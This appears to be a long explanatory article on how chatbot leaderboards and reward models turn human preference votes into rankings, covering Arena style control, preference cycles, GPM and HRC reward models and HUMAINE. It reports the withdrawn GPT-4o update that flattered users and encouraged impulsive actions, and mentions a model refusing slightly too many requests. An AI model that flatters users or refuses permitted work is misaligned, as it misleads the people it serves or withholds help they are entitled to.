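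Their comparison with random groups is more informative. Scores were much more spread out when votes were grouped by language than when they were grouped at random, while grouping them by task alone or by hour made little difference. This is good evidence of real differences between languages if the random groups had as few votes as the language groups and a similar mix of models. If the random groups were larger, their scores would be closer together regardless of users' preferences.

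Some of the difference between languages is probably real, since a model that writes good English may write poor Arabic. But this wouldn't mean Arabic speakers have different tastes, because they would be judging different answers. Users of both languages might agree completely if they could read both sets. The data also don't identify voters, so they can't be used to distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person, as Moondra and colleagues acknowledge.

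### Five rankings instead of one

Moondra and colleagues propose a portfolio instead of a single global ranking. A portfolio is a small set of rankings that together fit most votes. A ranking covers a vote if the chance of winning it gave the losing model is within a set limit, and a portfolio covers a vote if any of its rankings does. They build portfolios by repeatedly adding the ranking that covers the most uncovered votes, or by solving an optimization problem to find the smallest set. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same limit.

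This measure rewards overconfidence. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and a ranking covers a vote only if it gives the loser at most a 35% chance of winning. A ranking that correctly gives A a 60% chance covers none of these votes, because it gives the loser a 40% chance when A wins and a 60% chance when B wins. Two bad rankings, one giving A a nearly 100% chance and the other giving B the same, together cover all of them.

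Five rankings with confident but random predictions would cover about 97% of votes, because only one vote in 32 would go against all five. So the reported 96% is weak evidence that users fall into five groups. One portfolio, chosen for a maximum of 35%, consists of rankings from Thai votes, Dutch votes on creativity, Japanese votes on mathematics, Arabic votes on code and Romanian votes on specialist knowledge. These groups are unlikely to account for 95% of Arena's votes, so most of the coverage must come from votes in other languages or on other tasks.

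Moondra and colleagues also choose portfolios of language models, and report that six well-chosen models cover twice as many votes as the top six in the global ranking. A vote shows only which of two models someone preferred, so they use all 389 fitted rankings (the 388 group rankings and the global one), including the overconfident ones, to estimate how much that voter would like the other models. The totals are also hard to compare, because Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first in both the global list and one of the portfolios, but on its own covers 10.6% of votes in the global list and 16.2% in the portfolio.

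The idea of offering several rankings doesn't depend on these figures. If users fell into two camps, two rankings would describe everyone perfectly. To be convincing, a set of rankings would have to predict new votes, and users would need a way to tell in advance which ranking applies to them.

### Rankings for 115 individual users

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) fitted a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena users. The votes came from a public Arena dataset that covers 20 models and identifies voters. The 115 were the users with at least 25 votes, less than 1% of the 13,383 in the dataset, and they had asked an average of 59 different questions each.

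For each user, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the user's personal ranking and the global ranking, counting only models that the user had judged. A correlation of 1 means both rankings put the models in the same order, and 0 means the rankings have no relationship.

| Rating method | Mean correlation with the global ranking | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.43 | −0.32 to 0.90 |
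| Bradley–Terry | 0.04 | −0.55 to 0.75 |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the global ranking is a poor guide for most users. But a personal ranking based on so few votes would differ from the global one even if everyone had the same preferences. With 59 votes, each of 20 models appears about six times, and a win rate from six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. If the models' true win rates are evenly spread between 30% and 70%, the ranking of a user who shares the global preferences would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the global ranking. If that user cast 25 votes, the correlation would be below 0.4. The average correlation of 0.43 under Elo is therefore close to what chance alone would produce.

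The average of 0.04 under Bradley–Terry is harder to explain, because it comes from the same votes as the Elo result. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths away individual differences that a Bradley–Terry fit captures. But sparse data also distorts a Bradley–Terry fit more easily, since the fit can give an extreme score to a model that won its only vote, while their Elo updates move a rating by at most 32 points per vote. A gap this large between the two methods is a reason to distrust at least one of them.

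Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict personal ratings from the topics and writing style of each user's questions. If all users had the same preferences, this information should not help. Using it reduced the average error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average rating for everyone. This is some evidence that users' preferences really differ, but the test covered only 18 users, and they chose the design of their prediction models based on results for the same 18.

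A more direct check would split each user's votes in half and fit a ranking to each half. If people really differ, a user's two rankings should agree with each other more than with rankings fitted to equally many votes from other people. The active users have enough votes for a rough version, at least when the results are averaged over all of them.

### When two votes change the leader

A ranking can also be fragile when users don't disagree systematically. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leading models. In one set of Arena votes, removing just two (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

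Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, Huang and colleagues use a formula to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They remove the votes that contribute most, fit the scores again and check whether the order has changed. The removed votes can involve any models, not just those two. A strong model's loss to a weak one pulls its score down much more than a loss to an equal. Because the method fits the scores again, every change it reports is real, but it may miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the order.

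The result mainly shows that the top two scores were almost equal. It doesn't mean that losing two random votes is likely to change the leader, because the removed votes were chosen to have the largest effect. If 50,000 people chose between two equally good models, a lead of a few votes would be unremarkable, and removing a few of the leader's votes would reverse it. Huang and colleagues also find that sensitivity depends on the gap between the scores.

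Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert judges and carefully written questions, were more robust than Arena's. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because of the experts and questions, though wider gaps between the models could also explain it. Rankings based on human votes were about as sensitive as those based on LLM judges.

More votes would eventually show which of two nearly equal models has the higher average. But even knowing every win rate exactly would not solve the problem for the 40% of users in the smaller camp.

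### How well one set of scores predicts Arena votes

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* compares the Bradley–Terry model with more flexible ones on 1,374,996 Arena votes about 129 chatbots. It includes a test on held-out data, which the studies of languages and individual users mostly lack. One extension gives each chatbot a score that varies randomly from vote to vote, and lets the scores of two chatbots vary together. This can represent a simple kind of disagreement, in which people who like one chatbot also tend to like another.

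The error below is the typical difference between the predicted and actual number of wins for a pair, with frequently compared pairs counting more. Ties count as half a win for each side.

| Model | Parameters | Error on the votes used for fitting | Error on the hidden 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 129 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| With scores that vary together | 645 | 17.4 | 27.1 |

The extension fits the known votes much better but predicts the hidden ones hardly any better, and it does slightly worse on another measure of error. Most of the improvement on known votes therefore probably came from fitting noise. The language rankings may likewise look better than they are if they are judged by how well they fit their own votes.

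The comparison does not test for cycles, because the extended model always gives the option with the higher average score the better chance of winning. It can therefore represent a polarizing model but not three models that beat each other in a circle. A direct test would fit a formula that allows cycles, such as multidimensional Elo, and compare its predictions with Bradley–Terry's on votes not used for fitting. Even good predictions of pairwise results would not rule out the two-camp problem, since Haghtalab and colleagues' two populations produce the same results for every pair.

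### A ranking for each prompt

Several of Arena's developers helped create Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a 2025 method that produces a separate ranking for each prompt. It trains a language model to read a prompt and output a Bradley–Terry score for each competing model. A single prompt usually has only one vote, so the method has to learn from votes on similar prompts. Its ranking for a coding question can differ from its ranking for a poem, even though each ranking has one score per model. Win rates averaged over many prompts can still form a cycle, as the majorities did among the three groups of users.

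Prompt-to-Leaderboard works if people disagree because they ask different things. But if two people type the same question and one wants a short answer while the other wants a long one, they get the same ranking. Haghtalab and colleagues keep a single leaderboard but try to give every large group a model it likes near the top, whether or not anyone can identify the group from its prompts. Their method needs several votes from each person, while Prompt-to-Leaderboard can learn from single votes by many people.

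## Style and substance in Arena scores

Two people may vote for the same answer for different reasons, one because they find it more accurate and the other because they like its length, layout or friendly tone. Arena counts both votes the same way, so a developer can raise a model's score by changing the style of its answers, even if they get no more accurate.

In August 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's strongest model. Nathan Lambert read battles between the two for his Interconnects article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*. He noticed that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests. LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, then measured how much such traits affect the ranking and introduced a correction called style control.

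### Adding style to the fit

The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) keeps the Bradley–Terry scores and adds one term for each measured difference in style:

log-odds of A beating B = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z values are the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. LMSYS measures length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The fit estimates the coefficients γ together with the scores, and every model and prompt shares the same four coefficients. Each z is a relative difference:

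z = normalized value of (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Comparing a 520-token answer with a 500-token one gives 20/1,020, or 0.02 before normalizing. Comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives 20/60, or 0.33, because the same 20-token difference is a much larger share of the combined length when the answers are short.

If two answers have the same length and formatting, every z is zero and the prediction depends only on the models' scores. The adjusted scores therefore estimate which model would win if both answered in the same style.

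For example, suppose models A and B meet in 1,000 votes, and A often writes the longer answer:

| A's answer | Votes | A's wins | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer by one unit of z | 800 | 434 | 54.2% |
| Same length | 200 | 96 | 48.0% |
| All votes | 1,000 | 530 | 53.0% |

An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit uses only the last row and puts A 21 Elo points ahead of B. Style control uses the first two rows. The votes on answers of equal length give s(A) − s(B) = ln(96/104) = −0.08, and the votes where A's answer is longer give −0.08 + γ = ln(434/366) = 0.17, so γ is 0.25. With length held fixed, A is 14 Elo points behind B.

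The 200 votes on answers of equal length are needed to separate the effect of length from the quality of A's answers. If A's answer were always longer by the same amount, the votes between A and B would not be enough to do this. Estimating γ would then require votes on other pairs of models and the assumption that length has the same effect for A and B.

### How much length and formatting count

The coefficient in the example is close to the one LMSYS found in real votes:

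| Feature | Coefficient | In Elo points | Coefficient if the fit ignores length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

If one unit of z is a standard deviation, as is usual in such regressions, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 1.28 times the odds of winning. Between equally rated models, the longer answer wins 56% of the time, which is equivalent to a 43-point rating advantage. That is large for Arena, where only 26 points separated the first and tenth models on the text leaderboard in November 2026.

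Formatting has a small effect when the fit includes length. When the fit leaves length out, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the coefficient includes part of the effect of length.

Style control moved some models a long way:

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
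| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth on all prompts and from second to a tie for first on hard prompts. The leader, a version of ChatGPT-4o, stayed first on both lists. So style explained much of GPT-4o-mini's surprising rank, but it was not the main reason the top model ranked first. The changes in rank look larger than the changes in score because many models had nearly equal scores, so a few points could move one past several others.

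The difference persisted in later rankings. In a copy of an early 2025 leaderboard on Hugging Face, Grok 3 ranks first without style control and third with it.

### Tone and emoji

Newer models had become more emotionally expressive, and in April 2025 LMArena tested whether this also won votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time.

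Of the five tones, very positive did best, followed by positive, very negative, neutral and negative, and each tone beat every tone below it. The strong result for very negative answers is odd, and Arena suggests that it comes from users who ask a chatbot to insult or make fun of them. When a user asks for a harsh tone, the tone is part of the substance of the answer.

The raw win rates exaggerate the effect of tone, because the cheerful answers may have come from better models or been longer. When LMArena added tone and emoji to the style-controlled fit, length had a coefficient of 0.238, a very positive tone 0.029 and a neutral tone −0.026. The coefficient for emoji was −0.004, so adding emoji probably doesn't help by itself. The added controls still changed the ranking noticeably. Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while Claude 3.7, which has a more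 subdued style, rose.

### What Arena adjusts for now

LMArena planned to adjust for tone and emoji in all its categories. But when Arena (2025) released 140,000 conversations that July, the style control data consisted of token and formatting counts, so length and formatting seem to have remained the standard adjustment. The coefficients had stayed fairly stable over the preceding three months. Arena's later corrections for position and company work the same way.

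Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The style-controlled text ranking appears to be the default. In August 2025, however, Arena switched the search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking because style affected votes on search answers differently. That difference casts doubt on the assumption that each style coefficient is the same everywhere. People who want a source may prefer a short answer, while people who ask for an explanation may want a long one, and a single length coefficient averages over both.

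If the November 2026 ranking is style-controlled, Gemini 4 Carbon's expected 52.9% of decisive votes against Claude Opus 5.5 applies only to answers of the same length and formatting. Gemini's actual share could be higher if its answers are usually longer than Claude's.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. The version Meta released for download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard.

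LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy did not match what it expected from developers. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could read the answers, and changed its rules to prevent similar confusion. Arena (2026) now lists only generally available models.

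The episode shows that a score applies to one version of a model, and that training for human preference can move a model by about 30 places. It is weaker evidence about style, because nobody outside Meta knows everything that differed between the two versions. The customized version may have been more helpful as well as more cheerful. Its rank dropped when LMArena adjusted for style and tone, so presentation probably explains part of its high rank. Measuring how much would require rewriting the released version's answers in the customized version's style, without changing their content, and having users compare the rewrites with the originals.

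The voters may also have been right about what they liked. They preferred the experimental answers without knowing which model had written them. Using those votes to judge a model that wrote differently misled people.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

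In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

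This is good evidence that people can approve of individual answers while the model becomes worse for them overall. A user who shows ChatGPT a bad business plan may enjoy the praise and only later regret following the advice. A vote or a thumbs-up is given too early to reflect that regret. The episode also shows that when a developer combines several signals into one reward, a gain on one can hide a loss on another.

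But it doesn't show that Arena caused the problem. OpenAI put part of the blame on feedback from ChatGPT, where a user rates one answer instead of choosing between two. Style control would not have been a reliable safeguard either, because an answer that praises a bad plan can have the same length and formatting as one that criticizes it. A measure of tone might have caught some of the flattery, but a chatbot can agree with a false claim in neutral language.

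### Should style be removed at all?

Style sometimes makes an answer more useful. Numbered steps make a repair easier to follow, and a longer answer may include a warning that a shorter one lacks. LMSYS acknowledges that deciding which features count as confounders is partly a matter of interpretation. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use will see its answers with their actual length and layout, so the unadjusted score is arguably the better guide to what she will like. The adjusted score is more useful to someone who plans to tell the model how to format its answers, or who suspects that developers are padding answers to win votes.

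Removing the effect of style requires measuring it correctly, and a regression on ordinary votes may not do so. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes its answers longer and can also make them more accurate. Suppose model A does this on half of all questions. It beats model B 60% of the time on those questions and 50% on the others, where both answers are equally long. Style control attributes the whole advantage to length and rates the models as equal, although A gives more correct answers.

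The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the fit included length. The coefficient for length could fall similarly if the fit included accuracy, but Arena has no measure of accuracy for most prompts. Refusals cause the same problem because they are usually short. If Claude loses votes by refusing reasonable requests, adjusting for length partly removes that penalty. LMSYS mentions words associated with refusals as a possible feature, but its published fit does not include them.

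Both models answer the same prompt, so hard questions that need long answers don't distort the comparison by themselves. But the length of an answer still depends on the model, and whatever makes a model write more may also make its answer better. For this reason, LMSYS calls its analysis observational and said it hoped to run randomized trials.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji came closer to a controlled experiment by having crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-generated answers with deliberate flaws. These judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Because the researchers chose the flaws, the tendency of better models to write longer answers can't explain the result. The study shows that people and language models can both favour a well-presented answer despite its factual errors,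 but it doesn't isolate the effect of style, because an answer that is too short also leaves out content.

Style control can't correct such a mistake, because honesty can't be counted the way headings can. Anything the formula doesn't measure remains part of the model's score, including accurate facts and sound reasoning, but also flattery, false confidence and errors that the voters missed. The adjusted score is therefore not a measure of substance.

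The adjusted ranking also gives each model one number. When two answers have the same length and formatting, its prediction depends only on the difference between the two models' scores, so style control can't represent a cycle among models whose answers match in style.

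## Reward models that can represent cycles

Developers train chatbots with a reward model, a language model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a Bradley–Terry score. Unlike an Arena rating, this score depends on the prompt, and the reward model can score responses that nobody has judged. But each response still gets one number, so the scores rank all the responses to a prompt in a single order.

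### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose people always choose response A over B, B over C, and C over A. A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot predict all three choices, because it would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. It can predict two of them, for example by ranking the responses A, B, C and getting only C against A wrong. Its accuracy on the cycle is therefore at most 67%, however much data it is trained on.

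It may do worse, because the best Bradley–Terry fit to this cycle gives all three responses the same score. Tiny differences left over from training then determine the order. Three of the six possible orders get two comparisons right and the other three get only one, so a random order gets half the comparisons right on average.

The maximum accuracy is even lower when people's choices vary. If each response in the cycle wins two thirds of its votes against the next, as with the three groups of users, a model that could represent the cycle would predict 67% of votes correctly. A model with one score per response would predict 67% correctly on two of the pairs and 33% on the third, or 56% overall.

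On a whole dataset, cycles usually reduce accuracy much less. If every prompt has three responses and 3% of these triples form cycles, a reward model that gives each response one score can match at most 99% of the comparisons, because it must get at least one wrong in each cycle. The most cyclic judge that Jahan and colleagues tested formed cycles in 15.3% of triples, and this kind of reward model could still reproduce 95% of such a judge's choices.

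### From one score to a vector

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, remove this ceiling with the General Preference Model, or GPM. It gives each response a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a score. With two coordinates, x and y, the formula is:

log-odds of A beating B = x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)

This is the same algebra as the extra term in multidimensional Elo. To calculate it, we can rotate A's vector a quarter turn anticlockwise, which changes (x, y) to (−y, x), then multiply the result by B's vector coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. For example, take three vectors spaced evenly around a circle:

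| Response | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

- A against B: 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- B against C: (−0.5) × (−0.87) − 0.87 × (−0.5) = 0.87
- C against A: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

Log-odds of 0.87 mean a 70% chance of winning, so A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. GPM also multiplies the log-odds by a weight that it calculates from the prompt. A weight of 0.8 would reduce the log-odds to ln 2 and reproduce the two-to-one cycle.

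If every response has the same y, the formula reduces to y × (x(A) − x(B)), which is a Bradley–Terry model. As in multidimensional Elo, more complicated preferences need more coordinates. Zhang and colleagues prove that having twice as many coordinates as responses is enough to reproduce any table of log-odds.

Multidimensional Elo fits coordinates to a fixed list of players, but GPM uses a language model to calculate them from a response's text, so it also works for new responses. A language model that reads two responses together and chooses one can also represent cycles, but comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 readings, while GPM needs only 100. The choice can also depend on which response comes first, whereas swapping the responses in GPM's formula only reverses the sign of the score.

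### Cycles made by changing the criterion

To test GPM on cycles, Zhang and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates several responses to each prompt for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses that form a cycle when the criterion changes between comparisons. In their example, A is more honest than B, B is more helpful than C, and C is more honest than A. They recorded these results as preferences in four datasets of 216 to 363 instances each. They then trained both kinds of model on this data, starting from the same small language model, Gemma-2B.

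| Criteria in the cycle | One score per response | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Only one of the four Bradley–Terry models performed like random guessing, although Zhang and colleagues describe the models that way. The other three came close to the 67% ceiling.

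GPM's perfect accuracy confirms that it can represent cycles. It is weaker evidence that GPM would recognize a cycle on a new prompt, because training made 50 passes over the data and the test comparisons came from the same dataset.

The test also doesn't show how often people's preferences cycle, because the researchers picked the responses and changed the criterion themselves. In their example, a judge who cared only about honesty would rank the responses C, A, B, with no cycle.

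Zhang and colleagues argue that cycles can also occur when the criteria stay the same. Their example is three responses about an arts centre in Mississippi. Some people might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it describes the right institution, and C to A because it is more thorough. But the reason changes at every step, and they report no votes that form this cycle. Each response's four ratings add up to 17 for C, 14 for A and 13 for B, which ranks the responses without a cycle.

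### Results on ordinary benchmarks

GPM also did better on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. On Gemma-2B, the average rose from 74.9% with one score per response to 82.3% with six coordinates. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 90.6% to 91.9% with eight.

Cycles are unlikely to explain these gains. A single pair of responses to a prompt can't form a cycle, so a model with one score per response could in principle get every comparison right. The extra coordinates may have made training easier, or the Bradley–Terry models may have been poorly trained.

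Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, trained both kinds of model again and found a much smaller difference on Gemma-2B:

| Model | Gemma-2B, Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2B, Huang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 74.9% | 79.8% | 90.6% | 90.5% |
| GPM, two coordinates | 80.3% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 91.1% |
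| GPM, four coordinates | 80.4% | 80.8% | 91.6% | 91.1% |

GPM's lead on Gemma-2B shrank from more than five points to about one, mainly because the Bradley–Terry model did better the second time. One possible reason is a difference in scaling during training. The formulas Zhang and colleagues give for their cyclic test multiply GPM's log-odds by 10 but leave the Bradley–Terry scores unchanged, while Huang and colleagues multiply both by 10.

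### A score plus a cyclic part

With two coordinates, GPM can represent a cycle among A, B and C, but not a fourth response D that beats all three. In the example above, the vectors of A, B and C add up to zero, so D's log-odds against them must also add up to zero. If D beats one of them, it has to lose to another. Huang and colleagues prove that two coordinates are too few for any cycle with a response that beats every member. Four can be enough, because one pair can represent the cycle and the other can put D ahead. But Huang and colleagues show that for any fixed number of coordinates, some arrangements of a cycle make such a response impossible.

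The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) therefore also gives each response an ordinary score. As in multidimensional Elo, the log-odds are the difference between the two responses' scores plus a cyclic term, which here comes from GPM's formula.

If the cyclic term is always between −1 and 1, and D's score is 3 points above the others, the log-odds of D beating any one of them are at least 2. D therefore wins at least 88% of the time, whatever cycle the others form.

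Huang and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that was better than all of them on the criteria used. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, which is what a model gets if it always prefers the best response and guesses the rest. It then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle, except for GPM with two coordinates, which failed to learn it. HRC with a score and two coordinates learned to prefer the best response faster than GPM with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy. A model that gives each response a single score could get at most five of the six comparisons right, or 83%. As in the earlier test, the cycles come from changing the criterion, so this test has the same main weakness.

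The improvement on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark that mostly asks for the best of four responses, was small:

| Model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| GPM, two coordinates | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| GPM, four coordinates | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| HRC, score and two coordinates | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| HRC, score and four coordinates | 57.1% | 70.7% |

HRC's best results are 1.2 and 0.9 points above the best alternatives. Some of this lead could come from luck or training details. Huang and colleagues scaled the vectors to a fixed length to improve the model, but when they removed this step from the four-coordinate version, its score on Llama rose by 0.6 points. They also emphasize HRC's results on questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 74.5% on Llama and the best alternative scored 73.5%. The published percentages are consistent with a set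 of 102 questions, which would make this a lead of one question.

The size of the cyclic term doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are, either. The term is purely cyclic only if the vectors of all responses average to zero. In one trained model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), so the term also ranks responses. Depending on its vector's direction, a response can gain or lose up to 0.53 in log-odds against that average, which has the same effect as a higher or lower score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic term may have captured some of the ranking.

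### How likely majority cycles are

Majority preferences can cycle even if no individual's preferences do. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if no pair is tied, scores can rank the majority's choice higher in every pair exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. The scores don't have to predict the size of the majority. They also prove that for a fixed panel of three or more people, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

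The simplest version of the theorem assumes that each person independently ranks all the responses and that every possible ranking is equally likely. Three people can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of those produce a majority cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 5.6%. We can split 300 responses into 100 separate triples. These are independent, so the chance that none has a cycle is 0.944^100, or about 0.3%. The true chance of avoiding a cycle is lower, because 300 responses contain more than four million triples. With only four responses, as in UltraFeedback, there are four triples, so the chance of a cycle is at most 22%.

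Agreement makes cycles rarer because people who share a ranking vote the same way on every pair. If more than half of a panel has the same ranking, the majority follows it and can't cycle. With three people and three responses, any two who agree are enough to prevent a cycle. Suppose each person gives a common ranking with some probability and otherwise picks one of the six rankings at random:

| Probability of giving the common ranking | Chance of a majority cycle |
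|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.6% |

Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model, which allows some agreement. Each response has a weight, and a person picks a favourite with probability proportional to weight, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed limits, because otherwise each new response could be so much better or worse than the others that nearly everyone would agree on its place.

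But the Luce model also implies that a person prefers A to B with probability weight(A) / (weight(A) + weight(B)). This is a Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. The population's preferences are therefore additive, and the cycles come from asking only a few people. If A has twice the weight of B, 67% of the population prefers A, but a majority of a three-person panel prefers B 26% of the time. With 101 people, this happens less than 0.1% of the time. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, a large enough panel would almost never produce a cycle.

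If all rankings are equally likely, cycles remain common even in large panels, but the vote on every pair is close to even, so equal scores would predict the vote shares almost perfectly. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect cycles when a few people rank many responses, but it doesn't show that scores misrepresent a large population. Lasting disagreements like those among the three groups of users are a stronger reason to expect that scores will do so, because asking more people from each group doesn't remove the cycle.

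### Training toward a Nash equilibrium

Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, in which two language models answer the same prompts. Each learns to write responses that people prefer to the other's, until neither can do better by changing its responses. The method needs only the probability that people prefer one response to another, so it can use cyclic preferences without turning them into scores.

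Liu and colleagues prove that, as in a maximal lottery, the equilibrium always chooses a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, if one exists. If there is no such response and there are no ties, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses. They present the equilibrium as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only in a limited sense. If 60% of users prefer A to every other response, the other 40% also get A every time. Even a mixture doesn't match responses to the users who prefer them.

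Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots with a related method. In each round, the chatbot writes several responses to every prompt, a preference model compares them, and training makes those with the best average results more likely. After three rounds, GPT-4-Turbo compared the chatbots' answers with a fixed set of answers on AlpacaEval:

| Preference model used in training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | Average length in tokens |
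|---|---|---|---|
| One score, Gemma-2B | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| GPM, Gemma-2B | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| One score, Llama-3.1-8B | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| GPM, Llama-3.1-8B | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

GPM led to more wins but also longer answers, and its lead disappeared after the correction for length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may favor answers that cover more aspects of a prompt. The judge's bias toward long answers is an equally plausible explanation for the wins.

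Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With preference models based on Gemma-2B, the length-corrected win rate after three rounds was 40.1% for the single-score model, 40.3% for GPM and 43.0% for HRC. With Llama-3.1-8B, HRC reached 40.6%, no better than the single-score model and slightly below GPM's 41.1%.

Huang and colleagues got their best results, 44.8% and 41.9%, by changing the weights of HRC's two parts during training. The cyclic part had a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the score's weight fell from 2 to 1.58. The improvement came from relying more on the score, so it is poor evidence that representing cycles made the chatbot better. When they gave the cyclic part more weight than the score throughout training, the result with Llama-3.1-8B fell to 38.7%.

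## Separate ratings for separate qualities

The reward-model tests produced cycles by changing the criterion between comparisons. If people judge helpfulness, honesty and style separately, each quality gets its own ranking, and switching criteria can no longer cause a cycle. Each separately rated quality is called an axis.

HUMAINE, a leaderboard that asks people about several qualities, belongs to Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research. One of HUMAINE's main arguments is that leaderboards need representative samples instead of self-selected visitors. Prolific sells access to such samples, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

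### How HUMAINE turns answers into ratings

The first release of Prolific's *HUMAINE* ranked 27 models from 21,352 sets of judgments. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a slightly larger version with 28 models and 23,404 participants. By July 2026 the leaderboard had 54 models, according to *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026).

The participants came from 22 groups in the United States and Britain, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages to two anonymous models at the same time. They then picked the better model, or a tie, on four axes: task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation; and trust, ethics and safety. In a fifth question, they chose the overall winner.

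HUMAINE extends the Bradley–Terry model to include ties:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z, where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

Here η is A's advantage over B for a particular participant, and ν sets how common ties are on that axis. If the models are equally good, η is 0 and the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν). That chance is 10% when ν is about 0.22 and 65% when ν is about 3.7.

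The advantage η is the difference between the two models' general scores plus the difference between their adjustments for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. The fit pulls these adjustments towards zero unless the data show consistent differences between groups. For the main leaderboard, Petrova and colleagues average the adjustments, weighting each group by its share of the population.

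HUMAINE still gives each model only one score per axis for a given kind of participant, so it can't represent a cycle within an axis. Averaging over groups can also hide a cycle, as it would if the three groups of users whose majorities formed one were age groups.

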